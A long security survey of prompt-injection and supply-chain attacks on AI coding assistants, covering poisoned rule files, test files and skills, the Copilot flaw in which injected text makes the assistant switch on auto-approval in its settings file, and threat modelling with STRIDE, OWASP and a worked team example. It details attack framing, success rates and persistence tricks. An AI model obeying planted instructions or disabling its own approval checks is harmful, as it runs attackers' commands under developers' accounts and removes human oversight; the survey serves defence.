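Developers often copy instruction files from the internet. One public collection for Cursor, awesome-cursorrules, has more than 33,000 stars on GitHub. If an attacker adds a line to such a file, the assistant treats that line as one of the project's conventions. The line might be an instruction to run a certain command before any other work, and a developer who imported the file for its advice on naming may never read it.

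In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a test framework called AIShellJack to measure how often this works. They wrote 314 payloads covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers use. They based the payloads on Atomic Red Team, an open-source library of security tests arranged by ATT&CK technique. Most payloads described an action, such as identifying all environment variables, and left the assistant to work out the command. Liu and colleagues removed words like "adversary" and "exfiltration" and placed each description under a heading that called it a mandatory first step, needed for debugging.

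In each test, AIShellJack used Cursor or GitHub Copilot to open a project containing a poisoned rule file, asked the assistant to refactor the code according to the rules, and logged the commands the assistant ran. Automatic approval was on in both editors, and each test was run once.

### What 41 and 84 per cent measure

People often quote AIShellJack's success rate as 41 to 84 per cent, a range that combines two comparisons. In the first, Liu and colleagues tested Cursor's Auto mode, in which Cursor chooses the model, on five projects, and the rate varied from 66.9 to 84.1 per cent. In the second, they compared editors and models on one of the five, a TypeScript project.

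| Editor | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Auto | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The 41 per cent is therefore the rate for one pairing of editor and model on one project, and the 84 per cent is the rate for another pairing on the project where it did worst. (For Cursor with Gemini, a second table in the paper gives 73.9 per cent.) Maloyan and Namiot misread the range as a difference between kinds of attack, with 84 per cent for data exfiltration and 41 per cent for persistence. In Cursor's Auto mode, the rates for those categories were 55.6 and 62.7 per cent, and exfiltration was the least successful of all 11 categories. Newer work, including *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), still repeats the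 range, although it describes editors and models from mid-2025.

The definition of success was fairly loose. A run counted as a success if the logged command shared at least a fifth of its parts with the expected one, or if any matching part went beyond routine setup. Two of the researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand and found that the automatic labels were right in 99.1 per cent of them. Of the successful attacks, 89.6 per cent had carried out the whole intended action, so counting only completed actions would lower the success rates by only about a tenth.

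The same model was considerably safer in Copilot than in Cursor, so the editor also affected safety. With Gemini, Copilot ignored the planted task and ran only ordinary development commands in 44.9 per cent of runs. Liu and colleagues could not tell why the editors differed because they could not see the editors' internal logs.

These attacks can succeed even without automatic approval of shell commands. In a further test, Liu and colleagues changed the planted instruction so that the assistant would write the malicious command into the project's main Python file. The resulting code contained the malicious pattern in 277 of 314 runs (88.2 per cent). A developer who manually approves every shell command but doesn't read the changed code would then run the attacker's command by starting their own program.

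Liu and colleagues also varied the framing of 20 payloads. Fifteen succeeded with both the "mandatory" heading and the debugging excuse, 17 with the heading alone, and at most one without the heading. The paper attributes success to strong framing in general, but these figures suggest that the heading's claim of priority made the difference and the excuse had no effect. Reviewers could look for that claim in rule files, though an attacker would presumably reword it.

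### Whether the developer's request matters

Liu and colleagues concluded that the developer's request hardly affects whether an attack succeeds. They tried five requests, including one just to rewrite the README, and 15 to 19 of 20 attacks succeeded with each. This makes sense for an instruction file, which the assistant reads whatever the task, but it may not hold for files that only some tasks involve.

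*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested such files by putting malicious code in the build configuration or tests of 20 real repositories, either directly or as a call to a script hidden deeper in the project. The researchers gave OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, four kinds of task, each worded in four styles and combined with three sets of skills and rules. With two payloads per repository, this made 1,920 runs. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if a planted secret reached a server they controlled, a much stricter test than AIShellJack's.

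| Task | Poisoned file | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Test file | 45.5% | 41.1–50.0% |
| Install and build the project | Configuration file | 24.9% | 21.2–28.9% |
| Add a requested feature | Test file | 14.8% | 11.9–18.2% |
| Fix a reported bug | Test file | 8.6% | 6.4–11.5% |

The paper reports a 4.5-fold difference, but the highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of 5.3. The build task used a different file from the others, so its rate reflects the file as well as the task, and the other three rows are easier to compare. An assistant asked to run the tests routinely executes the poisoned file, and Codex seldom warned about it. When Codex was fixing a bug, it read and changed code more selectively and was less likely to run the file. Zhu and colleagues found the same weakness in test runs with GPT-5.5 in Codex, with the open-source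 agent OpenCode, and with Claude Code. In the login session, the developer asked for a repair, but the assistant began by running a test, so judging the session's risk by the wording of the request would miss this step.

The wording of requests had a small effect. Very short, indirect requests lowered the odds of a successful attack by about 29 per cent, with a confidence interval that only just excludes no effect. Zhu and colleagues write in the abstract that vague requests make the assistant stop sooner, before it reaches the malicious code, but their results section contradicts this by claiming that such requests make it explore more thoroughly and discover that code. Until someone establishes which explanation is right, the finding is not a sound basis for advice on how to write requests.

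Security rules led the assistant to give warnings more often but did not reliably reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run. The protection from a sandbox without access to the secret or the network does not depend on when the warning comes.

The poisoned files in this study, like tools that contain malicious code, are closer to ordinary malware than to prompt injection. The assistant increases the danger because it builds and tests unfamiliar projects quickly, before anyone has read them.

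### Skills

A skill has much the same authority as an instruction file and can include its own scripts. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard in December, and Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and Codex have since adopted it. Each skill has a file called `SKILL.md`, which contains a short header followed by instructions. Guo, Jia and colleagues explain in *MalSkillBench* (2026) that the assistant reads the header when a session starts, the instructions when a request matches the header, and the scripts when the instructions call for them. An attacker can write a broad header so that the skill loads often, and put malicious steps in the instructions or scripts.

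Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, sort the threats into seven categories, grouped by how far an attack has got.

| Layer | Category | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the user | Supply chain compromise | A malicious skill enters a marketplace that requires no security review |
| Reaching the user | Consent abuse | A single approval gives the skill lasting permissions |
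| Acting | Prompt injection | The skill's text directs the model to do harm |
| Acting | Code execution | A bundled script, or something it downloads, runs on the machine |
| Acting | Data exfiltration | The skill sends credentials or source code to the attacker |
| Outlasting the session | Persistence | The skill alters memory or configuration files |
| Outlasting the session | Multi-agent propagation | The compromise passes to other agents in a chain |

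One malicious skill can easily fall into several of these categories, because they mix results, such as data exfiltration, with means, such as code execution. The layers are more useful than the categories because each suggests a different time to intervene: before installation, while the skill runs, or during clean-up.

Li and colleagues divide the categories into 19 scenarios and mark whether each comes from the standard itself or from a choice the standard leaves to individual products. The distinction matters because skills run with full access only in some installations. The same skill can run in a sandbox on Anthropic's API and with all the user's privileges in Claude Code, although Claude Code now also offers isolation modes.

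They trace the worst threats to three properties of the standard. A skill consists of instructions, so a defense cannot rely on separating instructions from data. One approval lasts indefinitely. A skill also does not have to declare, in any binding way, which files or services it needs. In December 2025, researchers demonstrated the danger of indefinite approval with a skill that ran live ransomware. Once the user had approved it, the skill could write files, download code and open network connections without asking again.

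Li and colleagues argue that gradual improvements alone cannot solve these problems. That seems right for skills that don't declare what they need, since neither users nor auditing tools can tell whether the sandbox is tight enough. But incremental measures are still worth having, because a sandbox that blocks the network stops a script from sending out an SSH key, whatever the skill declares.

*Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) follows a skill from writing and storage through retrieval, selection and execution to later updates. At retrieval and selection, an attacker can influence which skill is chosen by filling a description with popular keywords, inventing ratings, or publishing many near-copies so that one of them is likely to come up. An attack through an update resembles a rug pull, except that it can change both the instructions and the code of a skill the developer already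 trusts.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, tested how coding assistants respond once a malicious skill is in place. They had six language models disguise each of 471 real shell commands as a required preliminary step in an innocent-looking skill, which gave 2,826 skills. Over 5,629 completed runs, Gemini CLI attempted the harmful command in about 96 per cent of cases and Qwen Code in 72 to 74 per cent. The assistants explicitly recognised a danger in only 1.99 per cent of all runs.

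The Gemini figure is the more reliable of the two, because the three language models that judged each run by majority vote agreed no better than chance on Qwen Code's runs. Yang and colleagues found good agreement between the final labels and human judgements (kappa 0.85), but they warn that a single judge could have been wrong about Qwen Code by more than twenty percentage points. The two assistants differed most over exfiltration, where Gemini CLI attempted the command in 95.5 per cent of runs and Qwen Code in 38.5 per cent. Qwen Code sometimes declined a step because it lay outside the task, without calling it unsafe, which Gemini CLI never did. An assistant that keeps strictly to the task can apparently avoid some attacks it does not recognise.

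### How many published skills are dangerous

Published estimates of the share of bad skills differ by a factor of more than a hundred, mainly because researchers count different things. Li and colleagues cite the first result below, Yang and colleagues the second and fourth, and Guo and colleagues the third.

| Skills examined | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 42,447 | At least one vulnerability | 26.1% |
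| Skills on the ClawHub marketplace | Critical security flaws | 13.4% |
| 3,984 skills on ClawHub | Confirmed malicious payloads (76) | 1.9% |
| 98,380 | Skills whose behaviour was confirmed as malicious (157) | 0.16% |

A vulnerable skill has a weakness that someone could exploit. Its author may be honest but careless, for instance in requesting more access than the job needs. The scan of 42,447 skills looked for 14 patterns of this kind. Some of them also occur in legitimate skills, since a deployment skill has to read credentials and contact a server. A malicious skill does harm on purpose, and confirming this usually means running it and watching what it does. Requiring this confirmation excludes false alarms but misses any skill that does nothing harmful during the test.

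Counting skills that refer to untrusted outside sources would measure exposure to attack, which a skill can have without containing a flaw or having a malicious author. For example, a skill that tells the assistant to fetch its latest instructions from a web page may be harmless when someone scans it. If an attacker later takes control of the page, the skill becomes dangerous even though nothing in it has changed.

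Even the counts of confirmed malicious skills depend heavily on a few uploaders. Guo and colleagues found that 86 of the 157 skills in the last row came from a single upload that imitated well-known brands. One prolific attacker can therefore double the rate in a month. These figures don't measure a developer's chance of installing a malicious skill, which depends on how often people download each one.

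The uneven samples also distort tests of security scanners. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from public sources and generated another 3,214, keeping only those whose harmful behaviour they observed in a sandbox. The best specialised scanner found 98.4 per cent of the skills with malicious code but did badly on those that relied on malicious instructions. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs, ranked near the top on the collected skills but near the bottom on the full set. Most of the collected skills used the same trick, so a scanner could score well on them just by recognising it.

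### Settings files

A project's settings file can turn off the editor's approval requests, so an assistant that can edit the file can remove this restriction on its own actions. CVE-2025-53773, the Copilot flaw classified earlier as persistent, worked this way. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, written by one of the people who discovered the flaw, describes the steps.

1. The attacker plants an instruction in a source file, web page, issue or tool result.
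2. Copilot reads it and adds a line to `.vscode/settings.json` that turns on `chat.tools.autoApprove`. Copilot could write files in the project without approval, and it saved them to disk at once instead of presenting a change for review.
3. The setting takes effect immediately, so Copilot no longer asks before it runs a command or opens a web page.
4. Copilot runs the attacker's command under the developer's account.

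The approval prompt would have stopped the last step, but changing the file that controlled the prompt required no approval. The researcher reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft replied some weeks later that it was already tracking the problem, and released a fix in August.

The official record, MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), appeared on 12 August with a severity score of 7.8 out of 10. It lists Visual Studio 2022 as affected, from version 17.14.0 up to but not including 17.14.12. The public demonstration used VS Code, a different editor that the record does not list. A company that checked its software against this record alone could have overlooked its VS Code installations. The record also gives the attack vector as "local", which describes where the command runs, but the text that starts the attack can come from any web page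 the assistant reads.

A second record, CVE-2025-64660, followed on 20 November and covers VS Code before version 1.106.2, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64660* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute. Intruder's *CVE-2025-64660* (2025) reproduces a post by someone who claims to have bypassed the August fix and announces a larger disclosure, IDEsaster, within ten days. INCIBE's copy of the record gives a severity score of 8.0 and lists code execution as the impact, while Intruder's gives 5.7 and lists a security feature bypass.

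The researcher Ari Marzouk found more than 30 flaws in AI code editors and extensions over six months and named them IDEsaster. The Hacker News (2025) reported in December that 24 of them had CVE numbers and that the flaws affected Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Cline and several other products. Each combined a planted instruction with a legitimate feature of the editor. Marzouk said some of the attack chains worked in every AI editor he tested. Tenable's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) lists the August flaw under the IDEsaster name, and Embrace The Red credits Marzouk with finding it independently.

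A vendor that protects one settings file may leave others open. Embrace The Red also points to `.vscode/tasks.json`, which defines commands for the editor to run, and to the configuration that lists MCP servers. When a developer uses two assistants in one project, one can rewrite the other's list of permitted commands. Requiring a person's approval before an assistant changes any file that controls permissions would cover more cases than patching each file.

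### Text the assistant is meant only to read

The Copilot attack used text with no authority, such as a code comment, to change a file with a great deal of authority. Attackers who can alter only low-authority text may look for a way to do the same, because it gives them lasting control after the assistant reads the text once.

READMEs are a convenient starting point for attackers because developers who have just cloned a project often ask what it does. veganmosfet (2025) showed in *RCE via Indirect Prompt Injection in VSCode with Github Copilot* that asking Copilot to summarise a repository could lead it to run the attacker's code. The demonstration appeared in December, four months after the August patch. The request looked safe because the developer had not asked Copilot to run any commands.

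Code comments and issues work in the same way once the assistant opens them. An attacker using a web page needs no access to the project and only has to publish something the assistant is likely to find, such as an answer to a common error message. Attackers can also hide instructions from people in any of these texts. Embrace The Red made the Copilot attack work with invisible Unicode characters, but much less reliably. Models often refused to follow the hidden instructions, and VS Code usually marked the invisible characters.

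Better models help somewhat. According to The Stack, the GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant in tests of Copilot Chat, though he could still trick it reliably. He concluded that developers need to keep watching what the model does and that confirmation prompts have to stay for now. He was judging 2025 models, and the July 2026 results for tool poisoning suggest that some newer ones resist far better. Those tests did not involve repository text, so they don't measure how much better the newer models resist malicious instructions in a README.

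### XOXO: an attack without an instruction

In all these cases except Zhu and colleagues' test files, the attacker writes instructions for the model to follow. *XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) showed that renaming identifiers in the code can be enough to make the assistant write worse code.

In a demonstration by Štorek and colleagues, a contributor to a web application changed the variable name `USE_RAW_QUERIES` to `RAW_QUERIES`. Another developer later asked Copilot for a search feature. Copilot wrote a safe database query when the old name was in its context, but with the new name it put the user's text directly into the query, which allowed SQL injection. The result was consistent across sessions. The researchers believe GitHub has since fixed this particular case.

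To find harmful names automatically, they measure the model's confidence in its answer *y* after it has read code *c*:

α(c) = (1 / |y|) × Σ log p(yₜ | c, y₍<ₜ₎)

This is the average log probability of each token in the answer, given the code and the tokens before it. A lower value means the model is less certain and more likely to make mistakes. Štorek and colleagues also found that two renamings that each lower confidence usually lower it further when combined. Their search tries renamings one at a time, then combines them, starting with the most damaging, until the answer fails a test.

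Across eight models, the attack turned correct answers into faulty ones in an average of 83.67 per cent of cases. In a harder experiment, where the code had to work properly and still contain a security flaw, the average was 52.26 per cent. Many of the flawed answers left out a check, such as one that rejects dangerous characters, and reviewers tend to overlook a missing line more easily than a suspicious one.

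These rates assume an attacker who can make many attempts. The search needed between 20 and 501 queries on average to cause a bug and roughly 3,000 to 6,000 to cause a security flaw, so a single random renaming would succeed much less often. The attacker must also be able to commit to the project and guess what a colleague will ask for. The experiments prompted the model to follow the naming conventions of the surrounding code, which probably increased the influence of the names. They covered single Python functions and models that are now old, but not assistants that run their own tests and might catch some of the faults.

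Maloyan and Namiot include XOXO in their taxonomy of prompt injection, but it does not fit the usual definition because the model never follows an instruction from the attacker. "Context poisoning" is a better name for the wider group that includes both XOXO and prompt injection. Because XOXO contains no instructions, a filter that searches for commands cannot detect it, and training a model to rank the developer's instructions above a file's doesn't help. When Štorek and colleagues trained models on examples of the attack, it still succeeded more than 87 per cent of the time. They consider it promising to record which files influenced each answer, so that a developer can trace a fault to its source. Testing the generated code for security flaws should also help, because it can detect a flaw regardless of the cause.

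### Attacks that last and attacks that spread

A single-use attack ends with the session. In the GitHub issue case, the assistant leaks private files once, and the next session is safe unless the assistant reads the same issue again. The damage can outlast the session, because a stolen credential works until someone revokes it.

A persistent attack leaves behind a change that still works after the original text is gone. The change may be in the assistant's configuration, like the changed Copilot setting or a new line in an instruction file, or in the operating system. AIShellJack's payloads included scheduled tasks, new user accounts and changes to the file that controls who may log in over SSH. Deleting the poisoned rule file would not remove any of these, so after an attack a developer needs to check both the project's configuration and the machine.

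Embrace The Red explains how the Copilot flaw could have let an attack spread from one developer to another. Once the attacker's program ran on a developer's machine, it could search for other Git projects, add the malicious instruction to their files, and push the changes. Colleagues would download the files, and their assistants would read them. Each round needs an account that can write to a shared project and another vulnerable assistant, so protected branches and code review would slow the spread. Embrace The Red demonstrated control of the machine but only described the spread as a possibility.

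In February 2026, a real attack on the ClawHub skill marketplace reached many users without copying itself. Guo and colleagues, citing the Chinese security company Antiy, say that attackers uploaded 1,184 malicious skills disguised as legitimate ones. Li and colleagues write that the campaign "compromised" at least 1,184 skills, which could mean that attackers took over existing ones. Installing skills only from known publishers would protect a developer from most newly uploaded fakes, but not from a legitimate skill that attackers had taken over.

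The 703 skills that Guo and colleagues collected themselves support the first explanation, at least for this type of attack. Of these, 81 per cent came from two accounts, and 86.3 per cent listed a trustworthy-looking program as a supposed prerequisite, often a variant of `openclaw-agent`. A skill named `google-workspace`, for example, told the assistant to download this program in a password-protected archive and run it. The password probably helped hide the contents from scanners. The skill's instructions worked like a phishing email addressed to the assistant, and the program would have stayed on the machine after the developer removed the skill.

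Li and colleagues also cite a July 2026 campaign that reached more than 1.7 million installations, which is not the same as the number of victims, before defenders disrupted it. It collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and package-manager tokens from developers' computers and build servers. The stolen package-manager tokens could make the attack self-spreading, because they let their holder publish new releases under the developer's name. A large number of installations alone does not make an attack self-spreading.

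## Using a taxonomy to build a threat model

To write a threat model, a team decides what it wants to protect, who might attack it, which entry points they could use, and which controls will stop them. A published taxonomy helps mainly with the entry points, where it serves as a checklist. A developer who reads Maloyan and Namiot's tree will think to ask about package manifests and tool descriptions, even if neither has ever caused the team trouble. Each class also describes how an attack works, which helps the team identify some controls.

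The team has to work out what its system holds, who would want it, how likely an attack is and how much it would cost, because the people who compile a taxonomy don't know these things about a particular system. For example, the theft of a deployment credential gets the same label whether the credential opens a demonstration site or a payment service.

### STRIDE applied to MCP

Microsoft engineers devised STRIDE in 1999 as a method for finding threats to software. Its name comes from the initials of six kinds of failure. An analyst draws a diagram of how data moves through a system, marks the trust boundaries, and asks whether each kind of failure could happen at each component.

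*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies STRIDE to five components of an MCP system: the host and client together, the language model, the MCP server, the data stores and tools behind it, and the authorisation server. It lists 57 threats, 19 of them to the MCP server.

| Category | Meaning | Example from the study | Threats |
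|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | A fake server imitates a legitimate one | 6 |
| Tampering | Altering data or code without permission | A malicious update changes a trusted server | 22 |
| Repudiation | Being able to deny an action because no good record exists | Missing logs hinder an investigation | 1 |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to someone who should not have it | A public configuration file contains API keys | 16 |
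| Denial of service | Making a system unusable | Looping requests overload a server | 7 |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining permissions one should not have | A tool has far more access than it needs | 5 |

Huang and colleagues sorted threats from earlier lists into STRIDE categories, so their totals partly reflect what earlier authors chose to write down. Some of the sorting is inconsistent. A tool with a deceptively similar name counts as tampering, but tool shadowing, which they define as malicious tools masquerading as legitimate ones, counts as spoofing.

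They also scored each threat with DREAD, another Microsoft method. The analyst rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability from 0 to 10 and adds the ratings. Prompt injection scored the full 50, command injection 47.5 and tool poisoning 46.5.

Other scores show why a team should not copy them. "Cross-repository data theft", the outcome of the GitHub issue attack, scored only 18.5, partly because Huang and colleagues rated it "difficult or impossible" to reproduce, although Invariant Labs had demonstrated the attack in 2025. A mismatch between client and server schemas scored higher, at 33. Huang and colleagues gave exposure of configuration files containing API keys and tokens a score of 10, in the lowest band, because they assumed it would affect no users. They acknowledge that their scoring is subjective. Their list of threats is still a useful starting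 point, but each team needs to rate the threats for its own system.

### Where STRIDE puts an instruction the model obeys

Huang and colleagues classify both prompt injection and tool poisoning as tampering in STRIDE. Shen and colleagues, who mapped their 38 threats to STRIDE, classify poisoned tool descriptions as tampering but prompt injection as information disclosure. Under their mapping, a malicious instruction in a fetched web page is tampering if an analyst calls it resource content poisoning (MCP-12) and information disclosure if the analyst calls it indirect prompt injection (MCP-20).

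Neither tampering nor information disclosure fits the GitHub issue attack well. The attacker was allowed to open an issue, and GitHub's server delivered the text exactly as written, so a signature or hash would have confirmed that nobody had altered it. Information disclosure describes the result, private code becoming public, but an attacker could use the same kind of issue to insert a flaw into the login code without disclosing anything.

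Elevation of privilege is a closer fit, because a stranger's words took effect with the developer's permissions. STRIDE can therefore represent the attack if the analyst asks, at the point where the issue enters the model's context, whether the text could gain authority that its author doesn't have. An analyst who asks only whether someone could alter the text would miss the attack.

The tampering label is reasonable if it means that the attacker tampers with the model's goal, but the category then includes almost anything that influences a model. The label may also mislead engineers, who will probably respond with integrity checks. Those checks help against a rug pull but not against an issue that was malicious from the start.

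### The OWASP lists and MITRE ATLAS

Practitioners are more likely to start from a short list than from STRIDE or an academic catalogue. OWASP publishes one top ten for MCP and another for agents in general. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced the agent list in December 2025 and named incidents for six of its entries. The table pairs the two lists' entries by rank, and most pairs concern different subjects.

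| Rank | MCP Top 10 | Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Incident named for the agentic entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Token mismanagement and secret exposure | Agent goal hijack | EchoLeak |
| 2 | Privilege escalation via scope creep | Tool misuse and exploitation | Amazon Q |
| 3 | Tool poisoning | Identity and privilege abuse | None |
| 4 | Software supply chain attacks and dependency tampering | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | GitHub MCP exploit |
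| 5 | Command injection and execution | Unexpected code execution | AutoGPT remote code execution |
| 6 | Prompt injection via contextual payloads | Memory and context poisoning | Gemini memory attack |
| 7 | Insufficient authentication and authorisation | Insecure inter-agent communication | None |
| 8 | Lack of audit and telemetry | Cascading failures | None |
| 9 | Shadow MCP servers | Human-agent trust exploitation | None |
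| 10 | Context injection and over-sharing | Rogue agents | Replit meltdown |

The MCP list was still in beta in November 2026, the third of five planned phases. OWASP says the list draws on real threats, research and industry feedback, but gives no incident counts or scores to support the order of the entries. The tool poisoning entry covers compromised tool outputs as well as poisoned metadata, so it overlaps with the prompt injection entry. Shadow MCP servers are those that staff set up without approval, often for an experiment and with default passwords.

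Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that the agentic list had hundreds of contributors and a review board with members from organisations such as NIST, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute. This is good evidence that many specialists consider the ten risks important, but not that the first is more common or damaging than the fifth. They do not explain the ranking in the announcement.

The lists are also hard to use for counting incidents because researchers can classify the same attack differently. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give the GitHub attack as an example of a supply chain vulnerability. Shen and colleagues place it under three of their own threats, which they map to goal hijack, tool misuse, and memory and context poisoning in the same OWASP list, but not to supply chain vulnerabilities.

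Anyone who cites an entry by number should include the edition. Huang and colleagues use LLM07, from OWASP's separate list for language models, to mean insecure plugin design, but in the 2025 edition it means system prompt leakage.

MITRE ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI systems and has the same structure as MITRE ATT&CK. It groups attacks by tactic, the attacker's immediate aim, such as initial access or exfiltration, and by technique, the way of achieving that aim. It does not rank the techniques. Some of its case studies describe real incidents and others describe exercises by researchers, so a reader who wants to know whether criminals have used a technique has to check which kind of case it is.

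ATT&CK is a poor fit for planted instructions. Shen and colleagues point out that an analyst would have to file a poisoned tool description under "supply chain compromise", although the mechanism is entirely different. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) reports the same problem with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that connects a language model to a user's computer and messaging apps. The paper uses five of ATT&CK's tactics as stages of an attack and adds a sixth, "context manipulation", in which the attacker changes what the model believes without running any code. ATLAS includes prompt injection, but as a technique rather than a separate stage.

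### A small team's threat model

Suppose the login test belongs to a team of four developers. They keep a web application in a private repository and a client library in a public one, where anyone can open an issue. Their assistant has a shell on each developer's laptop, a GitHub MCP server whose token covers both repositories, and three skills from a public marketplace.

The team starts with its assets. An attacker who stole its deployment credential, which is on two of the laptops, could replace the live application. A malicious release of the library would harm the people who install it. Theft of the private source code would be embarrassing, but the code contains no customer data. The developers therefore decide that the credential and the library matter most, which they could not have learned from a taxonomy.

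Next, they draw the trust boundaries.

```
issues, web pages -----+
tool descriptions -----+--[1]--> model's --[2]--> shell, files, --[3]--> GitHub,
skills, repository ----+         context          GitHub token           internet
```

Outside text enters the context at the first boundary, the assistant acts on the model's output at the second, and data leaves the laptop at the third. A skill's script also crosses the second boundary, because the assistant runs code that an outsider wrote.

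The team then applies Maloyan and Namiot's three levels of attacker. Content authors, who plant text in issues or web pages, need only a free account. For this team, the tool publishers are the people who wrote the three skills, anyone who takes over their accounts, and anyone who tricks a developer into connecting a fake server. GitHub is a tool publisher too, but the team already trusts it with all its code. A network attacker would have difficulty here because the connection to GitHub is encrypted.

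| Threat | Attacker | Entry point | Objective | Control | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant copies private code into a public pull request | Content author | Issue on the public repository | Steal source code | A separate token for each repository | Repository administrator |
| The assistant reads the deployment credential and sends it out | Content author | Web page with documentation | Steal the credential | Credential kept off laptops; limits on network destinations | Deployment lead |
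| A new version of a skill downloads and runs a program | Tool publisher | Skill's instructions or script | Gain lasting access to a laptop | Reviewed copies only; sandbox | Skills reviewer |
| The assistant edits a settings or instruction file | Content author | Any text it reads | Control later sessions | Human approval for changes to these files | Repository administrator |
| An outsider's test runs malicious code | Content author | Test file in a pull request | Run code on a laptop | Sandbox without secrets | Reviewer of the pull request |
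| A developer connects a false GitHub server | Tool publisher | Server's code and tool definitions | Steal the token | Shared list of approved servers | Repository administrator |
| Someone intercepts a connection to a server | Network attacker | Unencrypted traffic | Steal the token | Encryption with certificate checks | Each developer |

The last column matters because vendors tend to regard checking tool definitions as someone else's job, as the replies to Shaikh and Montaruli showed. If the team doesn't name a person to do it, probably nobody will.

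With only the MCP Top 10, the team could easily have missed the malicious skill. The skills are in a folder on each laptop, and the assistant reads them and runs their scripts with its built-in tools, without sending any MCP message. The entry on compromised dependencies could be read broadly enough to include skills, but most people reading it would not think to look in that folder. The agentic list is more helpful because its supply chain entry covers agents in general. Suwansathit and colleagues treat the distribution of plugins and skills as a separate attack surface. In one of their cases, a malicious OpenClaw skill installed malware in two stages through the model's context and completely bypassed the framework's controls on commands.

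The team should also look for rows that an attacker could combine. An issue the assistant reads might lead it to edit an instruction file, and the altered file might later influence a session that has the deployment credential. Rating each row separately would understate this danger. In OpenClaw, Suwansathit and colleagues found three flaws, each rated moderate or high, that together let an attacker without a login go from a model's tool call to running code on the host.

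### Matching controls to classes of attack

| Class of attack | Most useful controls | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in issues, READMEs and web pages | Least privilege; separation of untrusted text from secrets | Harm within the remaining permissions |
| Poisoned or changed tool definitions | Approved servers; comparison with a stored copy | A harmful definition that someone approved |
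| Malicious skills, tests and server code | Sandboxing; network limits | Data sent through a permitted service |
| Changes to settings and instruction files | Human approval | A change the reviewer doesn't understand |
| Weak authentication and interception | Encryption, token checks and patches | Misuse of a valid token |
| Misleading code without instructions, such as XOXO | Security tests and code review | Flaws the tests don't cover |

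Least privilege means giving the assistant only the access its task requires, which limits the loss whichever entry point the attacker uses. GitHub lets users restrict a token to chosen repositories, so when the assistant works on public issues, the team can give it a token for the public repository alone. But the shell on the same laptop could still read a local copy of the private code, so the restriction works only if the sandbox also hides that copy.

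Permissions also tend to grow. Shen and colleagues describe an MCP server that starts with read-only access to GitHub, gains write access for a new feature, and keeps that access after the developers drop the feature. Shen and colleagues recommend that permissions expire after a fixed period, such as 90 days, so that someone has to justify renewing them.

Network limits can stop a script from sending a credential to an unknown address, but they don't stop an assistant from putting it in a GitHub comment, because the team has to allow access to GitHub. Keeping the deployment credential off the laptops is the stronger control.

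A sandbox is generally safer than a list of permitted commands. OpenClaw used such a list, and 77 of the 470 security advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues studied concerned the code that enforced it. That code identified each command from its text, and attackers got round this with line breaks, abbreviated options and programs that can act as many other programs. Sandboxes also need care, since another 39 advisories concerned OpenClaw's container boundary, where the strength of the isolation depended entirely on how the user had configured the container.

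Approval works best when the team reserves it for actions with serious consequences. Shen and colleagues describe how people who get frequent requests learn to approve them without reading, so an attacker can hide a dangerous action among routine ones. The team could let the assistant read project files and run tests in the sandbox without asking. The assistant would need approval to publish a release, push to the public repository or change a settings file, and each request would show the full content and destination.

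Meta's "Rule of Two", published in October 2025, gives a simple test for a whole session. Without human supervision, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

The team's present setup has all three. The developers could split the work into two sessions. In one, the assistant would handle public issues in a sandbox with no credentials or private code. In the other, it would deploy the application without reading any issues, web pages or third-party skills.

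The rule leaves gaps for this team. An assistant with no access to secrets can still put a flaw in the public library, which the developers consider one of their worst outcomes. If the two sessions share an instruction file, untrusted text from the first can also reach the second through an edit to that file. The developers would therefore still need to review releases and changes to instruction files.

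Detection filters have performed much worse against adaptive attackers than in their developers' evaluations. A team can use them as an extra layer, but should not depend on them for any important row of its threat model.

Security products may also cover less than a buyer expects. Shen and colleagues compared five MCP scanners and proxies against their list of 38 threats and reported that the five together covered at most 18, but their results table contains only ten different threats. None of the products covered indirect prompt injection, the mechanism behind the first two rows of the team's table. Shen and colleagues don't report testing the products with attacks, so even those ten may only be threats the products attempt to detect. Before buying a product, a team can make the same comparison with the rows of its own table.

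### Which documented threats researchers have demonstrated

A threat can appear in many lists without anyone having carried it out against a working agent. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, examined this difference in September 2026. They drew 32 families of threats from 66 studies and described each family in four dimensions:

T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩

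S is the set of affected surfaces, such as the agent's memory or its tools. B is the set of boundaries through which the attack enters or spreads. P is the set of security properties it violates, and A is the set of architectures in which researchers have tested it, such as a single agent or several agents in a chain. An attack can have several labels in each dimension.

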